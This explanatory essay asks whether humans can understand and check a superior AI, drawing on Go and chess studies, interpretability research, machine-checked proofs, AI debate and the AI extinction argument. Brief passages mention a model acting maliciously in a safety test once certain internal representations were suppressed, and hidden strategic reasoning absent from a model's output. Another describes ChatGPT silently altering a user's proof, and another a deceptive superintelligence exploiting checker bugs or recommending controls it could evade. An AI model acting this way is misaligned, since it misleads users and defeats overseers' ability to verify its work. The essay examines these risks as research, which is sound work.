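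*Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* (Brinkmann et al., 2022) reports that AlphaGo calculated a 1 in 10,000 chance of a human making move 37. AlphaGo could make such estimates because it had first learned how humans play from thousands of expert games, as Google DeepMind explains. The figure is less remarkable than it sounds. More than 300 points on the board were still empty, and a good player would never consider most of them, so plenty of terrible moves must have been about as unlikely. Move 37 was special because it was both unlikely and good.

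Google Arts & Culture quotes one person as saying that AlphaGo's move "goes against all conventional teaching". A stone in that position invites the opponent to build along the fourth line, which normally gives away too much territory at the side. Players now usually explain the move as a trade in which AlphaGo gave Lee the side in return for influence over the centre, where its other stones could use it. Territory and influence are among the first ideas a Go student learns, so the new part was the judgement that this trade was worth making in this position.

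This explanation is about as detailed as telling the hip patient that her bone was too soft to hold the implant unaided. It is true, but someone who knew nothing else about the move might try it in a position where it was a blunder. In the LessWrong discussion *what was so great about move 37*, one participant hopes for explanations good enough that a human with time to study them could use the strategy too. Another says there are no shortcuts, because AlphaGo just knows more about Go. A comment in the same discussion compares drawing in perspective with quantum chemistry. Both were beyond the ancient Egyptians and are possible for us, but quantum chemistry takes far more work to learn. The commenter sees no way to tell in advance which of the two a new idea will resemble.

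AlphaGo's successors soon made the gap much wider. In 2017, the world's top player, Ke Jie, lost 3–0 to AlphaGo Master. Gobet and Sala (2019), in *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity*, quote his verdict that no human had "touched the edge of the truth of Go". *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* gives a rating of 5,185 for the next version, AlphaGo Zero, while no human has passed 3,900. By the usual chess rating formula, the best human could expect about one point from 1,600 games against it.

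### Whether Go players learned or copied

If people understood nothing of the machines' play, their own play should have changed little. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, using more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. They used KataGo, another superhuman program, to score each of the first 60 moves of each game. The score is 100 minus the difference, in percentage points, between the chance of winning after KataGo's preferred move and the chance after the player's move. For example, if KataGo's move would have given a 52% chance of winning and the player's move gave 49%, the player scored 97.

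The quality of human play in Go hardly changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory in 2016 and the release of superhuman programs in 2017. *Computers and chess masters* describes a separate study, by Choi and colleagues, that found an improvement of more than half a percentage point within a year and about two points in less than two years. Younger players improved considerably more than older ones.

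Players also began to depart from known sequences of moves earlier in the game. Shin and colleagues identified the first move in each game that produced a sequence nobody had played before. Before superhuman programs appeared, these novel moves scored about 0.61 points lower than other moves, after adjusting for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards, the gap was about 0.09 points.

The obvious suspicion is that players had simply memorised the machines' moves. Shin and colleagues tested this in several ways:

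- They removed every move that matched KataGo's choice, about 40% of the total, and the remaining moves still improved.
- They looked at moves 21 to 50. By move 21, 99% of games have reached a sequence that nobody has played before, so players can hardly have memorised the right reply. These moves improved too.
- They looked at replies to an opponent who had just departed from KataGo's preferred line, where a memorised sequence would no longer help. Players had got better at these as well.
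- They added 600,000 machine moves to the records, dated just before the change, so that a move copied from a machine would be less likely to count as new. The rise in novelty was almost the same.

The players must therefore have learned something they could apply in positions they had never seen. Records alone make it harder to establish whether the machines were the cause, and Shin and colleagues leave open whether novelty led to the better play. *Computers and chess masters* reports some evidence on whether the machines were responsible. Go players in the Korean army, who had no access to the free Go program their peers used, did not improve significantly, while their peers did.

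KataGo scores the players' moves, so their scores would rise if they had merely copied the preferences built into programs like it, whether or not they had learned anything true about Go. This would be a serious problem in a field like literary criticism, but these programs beat every human, so the moves they rate highly are probably better.

Shin and colleagues also mention in passing that the quality of the first ten moves seems to have risen slightly and then fallen again in the 1980s. They suggest that experts may have found better openings and then abandoned them because they couldn't fully appreciate their value. This is speculation about a small bump in a graph, but a good idea could plausibly be lost this way. A player who tries a strange opening and loses with it twice may well conclude that it is bad, whereas she has a reason to persist if a machine rates it highly.

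### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knew

Better play doesn't show what concepts the players acquired, or whether the machine had any that people lacked. Chess research has come closer to answering these questions. AlphaZero, another DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, given only the rules. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, by McGrath and colleagues, found that many human chess concepts could be recovered from the program's internal activity, even though it had never seen a human game.

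The overlap is only partial. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025), Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues studied a different network that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but with only 50–65% accuracy in the deeper layers, which contribute more to its playing strength. They call the deeper representations "alien". The drop in accuracy shows that human concepts are harder to find there, but leaves open whether humans could learn whatever is there instead.

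Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to teach such concepts to people. They first had to find some, without knowing what they were looking for:

1. They took positions from AlphaZero's games where two late versions of the program, slightly different in strength, preferred different moves. These were likely to involve ideas that it had learned late.
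2. In each position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero chose with lines it had considered and rejected. They looked for the simplest pattern of internal activity that was consistently stronger along the chosen line, or consistently weaker if the plan was to avoid something. Each such pattern was a candidate concept.
3. They tested whether the candidate was teachable. The pupil was an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the finished one on fewer than a fifth of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. A useful concept had to help more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games.
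4. They tested whether the candidate was new. They tried to rebuild the pattern out of the activity that AlphaZero's games produce in the network, and then out of the activity that human games produce. They kept it only if AlphaZero's games always gave the closer match.

The third step removed 97.6% of the candidates, and the fourth removed 27.1% of the rest, leaving 17 or 18 out of every thousand. The other 98% were not necessarily beyond human understanding. Many candidates stood for familiar ideas or fitted only a single position, and teachability was tested on a neural network rather than on people. A concept that was easy for an early version of AlphaZero to learn might be hard for a person, or the reverse.

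Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then took part in the test. Each first tried puzzles that illustrated three or four of the surviving concepts, then saw AlphaZero's lines of play for those puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. The researchers never named or described the concepts to them. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

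| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 | +6 |

Together, the four grandmasters solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the lesson and 24 of 52 after it. They did better on eight of the 13 concepts, the same on three and worse on two. The journal gives grandmaster 4's second score as 7 of 15, but the 6% gain printed beside it fits the 7 of 16 in the preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023).

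In one of the puzzles, the grandmaster put a bishop on a natural central square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further along the same diagonal, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn to drive it away, and only then retreated to the grandmaster's square. This seemingly pointless detour weakens the defence around Black's king by drawing the pawn forward. Several moves later, White can give up the queen, worth nine points by the usual count, for a knight and a bishop worth six together, and still come out better, whereas the same sacrifice loses if the pawn hasn't advanced.

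A club player can follow that explanation. Every idea in it is familiar, including provoking a weakness and giving up material for an advantage later. As with move 37, the new part is combining them where a human would not think to look. Schut and colleagues suggest that human players have fixed expectations about which ideas matter in which positions, while AlphaZero puts less weight on keeping valuable pieces and switches more readily between sides of the board.

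It's much harder to say what this puzzle has in common with the others that illustrate the same concept. Schut and colleagues describe the concept but warn that their description may be incomplete and that the common element may not be clear. One grandmaster nevertheless improved from none out of four to two out of four on puzzles illustrating it. He called one of the moves "useful" but another idea in the same plan "not natural". He seems to have partly grasped the concept without being able to explain it.

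Four grandmasters are too few to settle much, and Grandmaster 4 improved by only a single puzzle. No comparison group saw ordinary puzzles instead, so some of the gain may have come from practice, from easier puzzles in the last round, or from learning to expect something strange. Schut and colleagues raise the last possibility, but think that top players are less open to it because they routinely look for unusual moves. They report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. Scores rose for eight concepts and fell for two, which implies a standard error of at least 0.3 if one simply compares the 13 concepts with one another. The gain would still be larger than chance usually produces, but by a much smaller margin.

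They call the experiment a proof of concept. It shows that a machine can have useful ideas missing from the record of human play, and that some people can quickly learn at least some of them, which the philosophical arguments had left open. The grandmasters still missed 28 of the 52 puzzles after the lesson. Their time was fixed, and they couldn't ask AlphaZero what it would do against a different reply, so nobody knows how many of those 28 they would have solved with a better teacher.

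### Reading a language model from the inside

A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as Anthropic's Claude, can do a much wider range of tasks than a chess program. It learned mostly from human writing, so it has had ample opportunity to pick up human concepts. But it stores what it learned as billions of numbers that its builders did not choose individually. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out from these numbers how a model does what it does. Hugging Face's *J-Space* describes this as reverse-engineering the model's computations.

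*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) describes the Jacobian lens, a new method developed by Anthropic's researchers for finding the words a language model is most disposed to say. A model processes text in a series of layers, each of which passes a long list of numbers to the next. For every word in the model's vocabulary, the researchers calculate how a small change to the numbers at a given layer would affect the chance that the model produces that word, immediately or later. They average this effect over a thousand texts to separate a general readiness to use the word from the influence of any one text. They can then turn the numbers at any moment into a list of the likeliest words. The method is named after the Jacobian, the mathematical object that records such effects.

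In one example, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply. It wrote only the numbers, but the lens picked up other words inside the model, including "halfway" and "done", which tracked its progress, and "thoughts" and "consciousness". In other cases, the lens showed that the model had noticed a bug in some code, or had identified what a protein does from its raw sequence, before it wrote anything about either.

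These internal words also affect what the model does. When the researchers suppressed this whole set of representations, the model still wrote fluently and understood its input, but it struggled with more complex reasoning. The words "fake" and "fictional" sometimes appeared during a safety test. When the researchers removed them, the model could behave maliciously in ways it otherwise had not. Someone who watched only the model's good behaviour would have explained it wrongly, or at least incompletely.

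The lens covers only a small part of what goes on inside the model. Gurnee and colleagues find that most of the model's internal features lie outside the set, and that in roughly the first third of the layers the lens produces mostly noise. The company Apolo, in a blog summary of the research, puts the set's share at a few percent of the variation in the model's internal activity. Its share of the computation could be larger, because a small part of the activity might do much of the reasoning. But the lens still misses much of what the model does, including most of what keeps its sentences grammatical.

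Another limitation matters more for a superior mind. The lens describes the inside of a model in words, and in its basic form only in single words or pieces of words from the model's vocabulary. If a model used a concept that no human had a word for, the lens could show only the nearest available words, or nothing intelligible. It is therefore much better suited to finding human concepts in a machine than any others. The chess researchers avoided this problem by teaching with examples, but a chess position is much easier to show someone than a plan for reorganising a company.

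Even a familiar word may not explain much. For example, the lens has revealed the word "leverage", which might appear because the model is planning to use leverage over somebody or because it has noticed that a character in a story has some. A reader needs the rest of the reasoning to tell which.

The evidence so far also comes mainly from the company that builds the model, though outsiders have had some influence on the research. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache say that they discussed the work with a member of the Anthropic team while it was under way, and that the report changed partly in response to their questions. Other researchers can also try the lens on models whose weights are public.

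An easier way to learn a model's reasons is to read the reasoning that many recent models write out before they answer, usually in ordinary language. But it is hard to know whether this reasoning describes what led to the answer, since a model can write a plausible argument for a conclusion it reached in some other way. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra had become a less dependable guide to what the model does. Gurnee and colleagues found signs of strategic thinking inside Claude that did not appear in its output. So a person could understand every sentence of a model's reasoning and still be unable to explain its decision.

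### From board games to broader minds

Go and chess are evidence against the simplest version of the claim that we could not comprehend a superior mind, which holds that a large enough gap in ability makes the stronger mind's thoughts inaccessible. AlphaGo Zero is about as far above the best human as the best human is above a fairly weak club player, if not further, yet professionals have learned from machines of this kind. Two players can evidently share a good deal of understanding even when their results differ greatly, as when a grandmaster teaches a beginner.

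But games make learning from a superior player unusually easy. The rules never change, both players can see the whole board, and everyone agrees who won. When a professional sees a strange move by a strong program, she knows the program nearly always wins, so it's worth spending a week finding out why the move works. She can then try it herself and get a result the same evening. A machine that made a strange proposal about monetary policy would have no comparable record, and the results might take ten years to appear and still be disputed. Checking a machine's advice is also a problem in mathematics, though there a formal proof can sometimes settle the matter.

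Schut and colleagues also filtered the chess concepts before any human saw them, keeping those that a pupil could learn from examples, so their success doesn't show what proportion of AlphaZero's knowledge can be learned this way. All four human pupils were in the top 0.004% of ranked players, and most people couldn't follow the puzzles at all. If the best experts in a field could only just learn a superior machine's ideas, everyone else would depend on those experts to explain what the machine was doing.

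People may also understand something that a superior machine gets wrong. Ars Technica's *Figuring out why AIs get flummoxed by some games* (2026) describes Go positions that would lose against a relative newcomer but easily defeat a strong program. Players who copy everything a superior program does will therefore sometimes copy its mistakes. Such weaknesses fit Chilson and Schwitzgebel's expectation that artificial minds will be superhuman in some respects and subhuman in others.

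AlphaZero's training did not reward it for hiding how it played, and the researchers could examine the same frozen version for as long as they liked. A machine would be harder to study if it behaved differently when it detected a test, or if a better version soon replaced it. AlphaGo Master beat Ke Jie in 2017, and within months it lost 89 of 100 games to AlphaGo Zero. A professional who had spent those months working out why Master played as it did would have learned a lot about Go, but she would have been studying a machine that was already weaker than its successor.

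## Checking answers that nobody understands

A Go player who never works out why a program made a move can still see who won the game. For many other questions too, checking an answer takes much less ability than finding it. If people could check a superior mind's answers, they could use the good ones and discard the bad ones without predicting its choices, explaining them or understanding its concepts.

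### Easier to check than to find

Anyone who can do long multiplication can confirm in a minute that 83 × 97 is 8,051. Someone given only 8,051 might look for its factors by dividing by each prime number in turn, and would fail 22 times before reaching 83. Finding factors gets harder much faster than checking them as the numbers grow. In 2020, researchers found the two prime factors of a 250-digit number called RSA-250, using as much computing as one processor core could do in about 2,700 years. Checking their answer by hand means multiplying two 125-digit numbers, which takes 15,625 single-digit multiplications and a lot of addition. A patient clerk could finish in a few weeks, and would then know that the factors were right without knowing anything about how the researchers found them.

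Some true claims, however, have no short proof. A machine can prove that a number has factors by showing them. To prove that a chess position is lost for White, it has to show a reply to every move White could make, then to every move after that, and the full list might be far too long to read.

### Proofs that no person can survey

Mathematicians met this problem in 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove the four-colour theorem. According to the theorem, four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring countries match. Appel and Haken showed that if some maps needed five colours, the smallest of them would have to contain at least one of more than 1,800 arrangements of countries. They also showed that a four-colouring of some smaller map can be turned into a four-colouring of any map containing one of these arrangements. The smallest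 map needing five colours could therefore be coloured with four, which is a contradiction. The computer took more than a thousand hours to go through the arrangements one by one.

The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979) that accepting this result changes what mathematicians mean by a proof. He thought a proof had to be surveyable, meaning that a mathematician can go through it and see that each step follows. Nobody had done this for the computer's part, which mathematicians believed because they had evidence that the computer worked, much as a chemist believes a reading because she trusts the instrument.

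Tymoczko imagined a Martian mathematician called Simon, who proves many important results that his colleagues can check. Later he announces results whose proofs are too long for them to check, and they come to accept "Simon says" as a proof. Tymoczko thought that appealing to a computer has the same form, although we have better grounds for trusting computers. A superintelligence with a good record would be in a similar position to Simon.

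Paul Teller replied in 1980 that surveying a proof is how people check that it is one, and is not part of what makes it a proof. On this view, Appel and Haken had introduced a new way of checking proofs without changing the concept of proof. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker pointed out that year that ordinary proofs also contain calculations, which people trust partly for empirical reasons. For example, a mathematician who adds up a long column of figures relies on her memory and on the written figures not changing.

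Human checking can also fail to settle a question. In 1998, Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* recounts that twelve referees spent four years on it and said they were 99% certain it was correct. Hales then started a project to check every step by machine, which he finished in 2014. Georges Gonthier had done the same for the four-colour theorem in 2005. People are still trusting a machine, as Tymoczko pointed out, but they are now trusting a small, general program tested on thousands of other proofs instead of one written for a single theorem.

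Since then, proofs have grown far too long for anyone to read. In 2016, Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek settled a question about Pythagorean triples, which are whole numbers such as 3, 4 and 5 that satisfy a² + b² = c². The question was whether every whole number can be coloured red or blue so that no triple is all one colour. This is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but not for those up to 7,825. The first half is easy to check, because a single working colouring proves it. Proving the second half requires showing that all 2⁷⁸²⁵ possible colourings fail. Their program eliminated huge groups of colourings at a time, and the record filled 200 terabytes. A person reading 10 bits per second would need about five million years to read it. A much simpler program can check the record, but nobody who relies on that program learns what is special about 7,825, if anything is.

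### Questioning a stronger mind

A weak checker may not need the whole argument if she can ask questions about it. Someone who can't tell two wines apart can find out whether her friend can by pouring one of them in secret and asking which it is. After twenty correct answers in a row, she can be confident that the wines differ and that her friend can taste the difference, even though she can't.

In the 1980s, Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson turned this idea into mathematics. Their example uses graphs, which are sets of dots joined by lines. Two graphs are isomorphic if someone can turn one into the other by relabelling the dots. A hexagon and a pair of separate triangles each have six dots and six lines, with two lines at every dot, yet no relabelling turns one into the other. With thousands of dots, the difference may be very hard to find. If two graphs are isomorphic, a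 stronger mind (the prover) can show the checker the relabelling. If they are not, there may be nothing short to show, so the checker runs a test:

1. She secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the two graphs.
2. She shuffles its labels at random and gives the result to the prover.
3. She asks which graph it came from.

If the graphs are not isomorphic, a strong enough prover always answers correctly. If they are isomorphic, the shuffled graph could equally well have come from either, so even an infinitely intelligent prover can only guess. Its chance of guessing right in all 20 rounds is 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. The checker must keep the coin toss secret, since a prover that could see it would pass every time.

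Computer scientists soon found that a checker can verify far more than this by questioning a prover. Suppose the prover claims that a formula's values, added up over every way of setting a hundred switches to 0 or 1, total K. The sum has about 10³⁰ terms. The checker asks the prover to treat the first switch as an unknown, sum over the other 99, and write the result as a short formula in that unknown. She confirms that this formula's values at 0 and 1 add up to K. Then she replaces the unknown with a random number and makes the prover defend the resulting value in the same way, with the second switch as the unknown.

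If K was false, the prover's short formula must have been false too, because the true one would not add up to K. Two different formulas of this kind agree at only a few points, so at a random point the prover almost certainly has to defend another false value. After a hundred rounds no switches remain, and the checker can calculate the last value herself. If she draws her numbers from a range of about a billion and the short formulas contain no power higher than a cube, the chance that a false claim passes is at most three in ten million.

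In 1990, Adi Shamir extended this method to prove that two classes of problems, IP and PSPACE, are the same. IP contains the problems whose answers a checker of modest power can verify by questioning a prover she doesn't trust. PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. "Modest" here means growing no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. These problems include working out which player can force a win in many board games on very large boards, for which nobody knows a short written proof. The prover can therefore be vastly more capable than the checker, and completely dishonest. But the question has to be mathematically exact, and the prover has to follow the checker's procedure.

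In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed something similar for questions in ordinary language. Two strong systems argue for different answers before a weaker judge. Suppose one system says that a ledger of a million entries totals £40 million, and its rival disagrees. The judge has time to read only one entry. She asks the first system for the total of each half and confirms that the two add up to £40 million. If the overall total is wrong, at least one of the halves is wrong, and the rival picks out a wrong one. They divide that half in the same way. After 20 divisions a single entry is left, and the judge looks it up.

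The judge reaches the right verdict only if the rival can find the mistake and has no reason to hide it. She must also be right about the last small step, and the argument must divide into parts that she can assess separately. These last two conditions are much easier to meet for a ledger than for a forecast about a war. Beth Barnes and Christiano described another problem in 2020. A dishonest debater can give a long argument with a mistake somewhere in it, and an honest opponent may be sure the argument is wrong but unable to say where. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras let the opponent estimate the probability that each part is correct instead of locating the mistake. They prove that this helps, provided the conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in those probabilities.

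Experiments have given debate moderate support. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues reported having language models debate questions about short stories that the judges had not read. Human judges answered correctly 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help, and judges that were weaker language models scored 76% instead of 48%. Later that year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues found that weak model judges did better with a debate than with one adviser who might be arguing for the wrong answer. Debate was clearly better than letting the judge answer alone, though, only when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked. In a 2025 study by Salman Rahman and colleagues, people with strong prior beliefs judged claims about COVID-19 and climate change up to about ten percentage points more accurately after a debate than after talking to a single adviser.

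Most of these judges lacked information rather than ability. A judge who hasn't read a story would understand it if she read it. It is much less certain that she could judge between two systems that disagreed about something she could not follow at all.

### The mathematics of 2026

In mathematics, people can now directly test whether they can check answers they don't understand, because AI systems have begun to prove theorems faster than anyone can read them. Much of the checking relies on Lean, a programming language for writing proofs so that a small program, called the kernel, can verify each step. A presentation from Lean (2026) describes an early success with a theorem of Peter Scholze, a Fields Medalist who had "small lingering doubts" about his own proof. The team verified it "without fully understanding the proof".

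In September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* presented a machine-made solution to one of the seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the problem asks whether a smooth flow can break down. According to the proof, it can, with the speed becoming infinite in a finite time. Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem* reported that about 10,000 AI agents reached a solution after 88 hours, and that the version in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, took another 17. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the result. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, told Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática* that the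 proof had also passed checkers that people built themselves.

OpenAI had also published a paper in English, which the Lean check did not cover. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared the paper with the Lean code in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* and found different arguments. At one point, OpenAI's paper bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives of a function, while the Lean code needs five and so proves something weaker. They also give a simple example of how this can happen. A user wanted to prove that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, but factored it wrongly as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0, the original gives 1 and the wrong factoring gives −1. When the user asked ChatGPT to write this proof in Lean, it used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without mentioning the change. Lean accepted the code, although the user's own argument was still wrong.

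Bastounis and colleagues do not say whether OpenAI's English paper is correct. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. Mathematicians can therefore trust the theorem, but no machine has checked the argument in the paper, which people would read to learn why the theorem is true.

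On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 more manuscripts by an unreleased model. It had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Only about 42% of the main results came with a Lean proof, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). Within a day, OpenAI had withdrawn three manuscripts and revised fourteen more. The three were withdrawn because a sign error had ruined an argument in one and a construction in two others that relied on it. OpenAI said its own audit found the problems, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, but Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts.

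Results without a Lean proof still have to be checked by people who understand the argument, and there are few of them. If each manuscript took a specialist two weeks, checking all 722 would take one person about 28 years. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty in his field, number theory. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that he considered seven relevant, and that only one had a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or repairable, but some to contain errors, perhaps serious ones. Another mathematician could not understand the paper on one of his favourite problems.

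The clearest case of checking without understanding is the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released on 20 November. The hypothesis, proposed in 1859, limits how far the prime numbers can stray from their average spacing, and it was probably the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. Alpöge chose the approach, and the company's model Claude supplied key steps. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. At one line a second for eight hours a day, a person would need more than a year and a half just to look at them. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can* describes a footnote in which Alpöge admits that he is not yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out, and that his own summary of them "might make zero sense".

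Eight days earlier, Buzzard had published four questions to ask about any proof that someone claims to have checked in Lean. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answers all of them within a day of the release:

1. *Is the formal statement the right one?* It was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, where experts had examined it.
2. *Does the code compile?* Dozens of people compiled it and got the same file.
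3. *Does the code prove that statement and not a similar one?* Two independent tools confirmed that it does.
4. *Does the proof exploit a fault in Lean?* Several checkers in different programming languages accepted it. Two of these come with their own formal proof that, if standard set theory is sound, they cannot accept a false proof.

One of the checkers took only 28 minutes. Sutherland, who ran a separate verification at MIT, put the chance of anything odd at approximately zero. The Clay Institute still listed the Riemann hypothesis as unsolved on 22 November, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

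Mathematicians got little of what they had hoped for from the check, since hardly anyone had doubted the hypothesis. "We really wanted to know why it was true," said James Maynard of Oxford. Brian Conrad of Stanford called it outrageous to release a proof that its author did not fully understand. Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago defended Alpöge and expected the real work on the hypothesis to start now.

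The difficulty may not last. Alpöge says that the code is full of garbage and expects most of the argument to turn out to be unnecessary once somebody finds a simpler route. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* mentions that mathematicians are also working through a 900-page draft proof by Alessandro Maria Masullo, who used no AI. If that draft is correct, a person could prove the same theorem without AI. So far, the Riemann proof has been too long and untidy for people to understand, but that doesn't make it a thought that no human could have.

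### Whether the theorem says what people meant

Proof checkers can be wrong. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an apparent disproof, produced with help from AI, of the Collatz conjecture, another famous open problem. Lean accepted it. The forum user skybrian, in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, quotes the developers' explanation that the disproof exploited a bug in the kernel. The developers fixed the bug an hour after receiving a report. A superintelligence that wanted to mislead people might look for such bugs, so a checker that has caught every honest mistake could still miss a deliberate deception. Using several versions of the kernel makes this harder because, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out, a bug in one is unlikely to be in another.

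Checking a proof with more kernels cannot show that the formal statement means what people intended. *Asking the Right Question* (2026) presents this as good news, because a person has to examine only the statement, while the machine can handle hundreds of pages of argument. Fermat's last theorem, for example, takes one line to state. But the paper warns that a valid proof of the wrong statement is worse than no proof. In Lean's arithmetic of natural numbers, 2 − 3 is 0, because the natural numbers don't include negative numbers. Someone using this arithmetic could prove that a company's income minus its costs is never below zero, even if the company were going bankrupt.

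Experts can disagree about whether a proved statement answers the original question, even when nobody disputes the proof. In October, OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, exists in the strict mathematical sense. Proving this is part of another of the Clay problems. A committee of physicists later released the Lean code. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, Peter Woit objects that the official description of the problem does not accept the weak kind of existence that OpenAI established unless the solver also proves further properties of the theory. If he is right, the code could be valid and still not answer the question. People have to read the official description and understand the physics to decide whether he is right.

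Checking is even harder outside mathematics. An engineer might prove that a bridge will stand under every load in her model, but she can't prove that the model matches the steel and the soil, so she has to test them. Medicine and materials science have nothing comparable to Lean. If a superintelligence proposed a drug, doctors could run a trial without understanding how the drug worked, but some of the harm might take decades to appear, as with the hip implant.

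A plan for a whole society is harder to check, because nobody can write down everything it should achieve. A government could ask for a plan that halves poverty within ten years without raising taxes, and a machine might prove that its plan meets both conditions in some economic model. The proof would not cover conditions that the government forgot to list, such as keeping elections. A rival system in a debate could point out the omission, and the judge would probably recognise it as serious. But if the rival objected that the plan would empty the countryside of young people, the judge could accept every forecast on both sides and still have to decide for herself whether the plan's benefits justified that loss.

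## From an intelligence we cannot comprehend to human extinction

Good called the ultraintelligent machine the last invention people need to make, on condition that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Gizmodo points out that people who quote him often leave out the condition. The condition is strange because advice on control is hardly urgent if the machine is already docile, and nobody should follow that advice if it isn't. A machine that only pretended to be docile could recommend controls that it knew how to evade. People would have to check those controls without the machine's help to tell whether it was pretending.

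Vinge thought that Good had captured how the intelligence explosion would start but had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. He denied that such a machine would be anyone's tool and doubted that its makers could safely build obedience into it. He thought that rules strict enough to be safe would make it less capable than a machine without them, so human competition would favour the more dangerous kind. He also thought some outcomes might be scarier than extinction, and he drew them from the ways people treat animals. Larger minds might keep minds of roughly human ability as components, some doing nothing but signal processing and others so single-minded that we would think them insane. Vinge recalled Good's proposed rule that you should treat your inferiors as you would like your superiors to treat you. He thought it a wonderful idea, but it is hard to say what a superior mind would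 gain by following it.

### The argument in four premises

Vinge did not try to prove that extinction would happen. Later writers have built an argument for it, which comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

1. A superintelligence could overpower humanity.
2. Its goals might not include human survival.
3. Pursuing those goals would conflict with human survival.
4. People could not foresee, detect or correct this in time.
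5. A superintelligence might therefore drive humanity extinct.

Our inability to comprehend such a mind supports the extinction argument in three ways. If we cannot predict its plans, it could overpower us by means nobody had thought to block. If we cannot explain its choices, we cannot be sure which goals produced them, so a machine with the wrong goals might look just like one with the right ones. And if we cannot check its plans beforehand, we can only judge them by their results, which is too late if the first bad result leaves nobody able to try again.

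The premise about conflict is a prediction about what the machine would do. It doesn't depend on the machine being incomprehensible, and anyone who accepts it must think we can understand such a mind at least well enough to make that prediction.

### Why its goals might leave us out

The claim about goals usually rests on the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom (2012) formulated in *The Superintelligent Will*. The thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends, which serves any end equally well. For example, a route planner can find the quickest way to a bank for a customer or a robber. A superintelligence could therefore care about nothing except calculating the digits of pi or counting the grains of sand on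 the island of Boracay.

Bostrom allows a few exceptions to the orthogonality thesis. A very simple system might be unable to hold complicated goals, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. But he thinks the thesis could survive even the discovery of objective moral facts, because a mind might plan brilliantly without understanding morality. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about pain on every day except future Tuesdays. The man would rather book an agonising operation for next Tuesday than have a slight headache on Wednesday. This preference may well be irrational, but he could still be very good at planning how to satisfy it.

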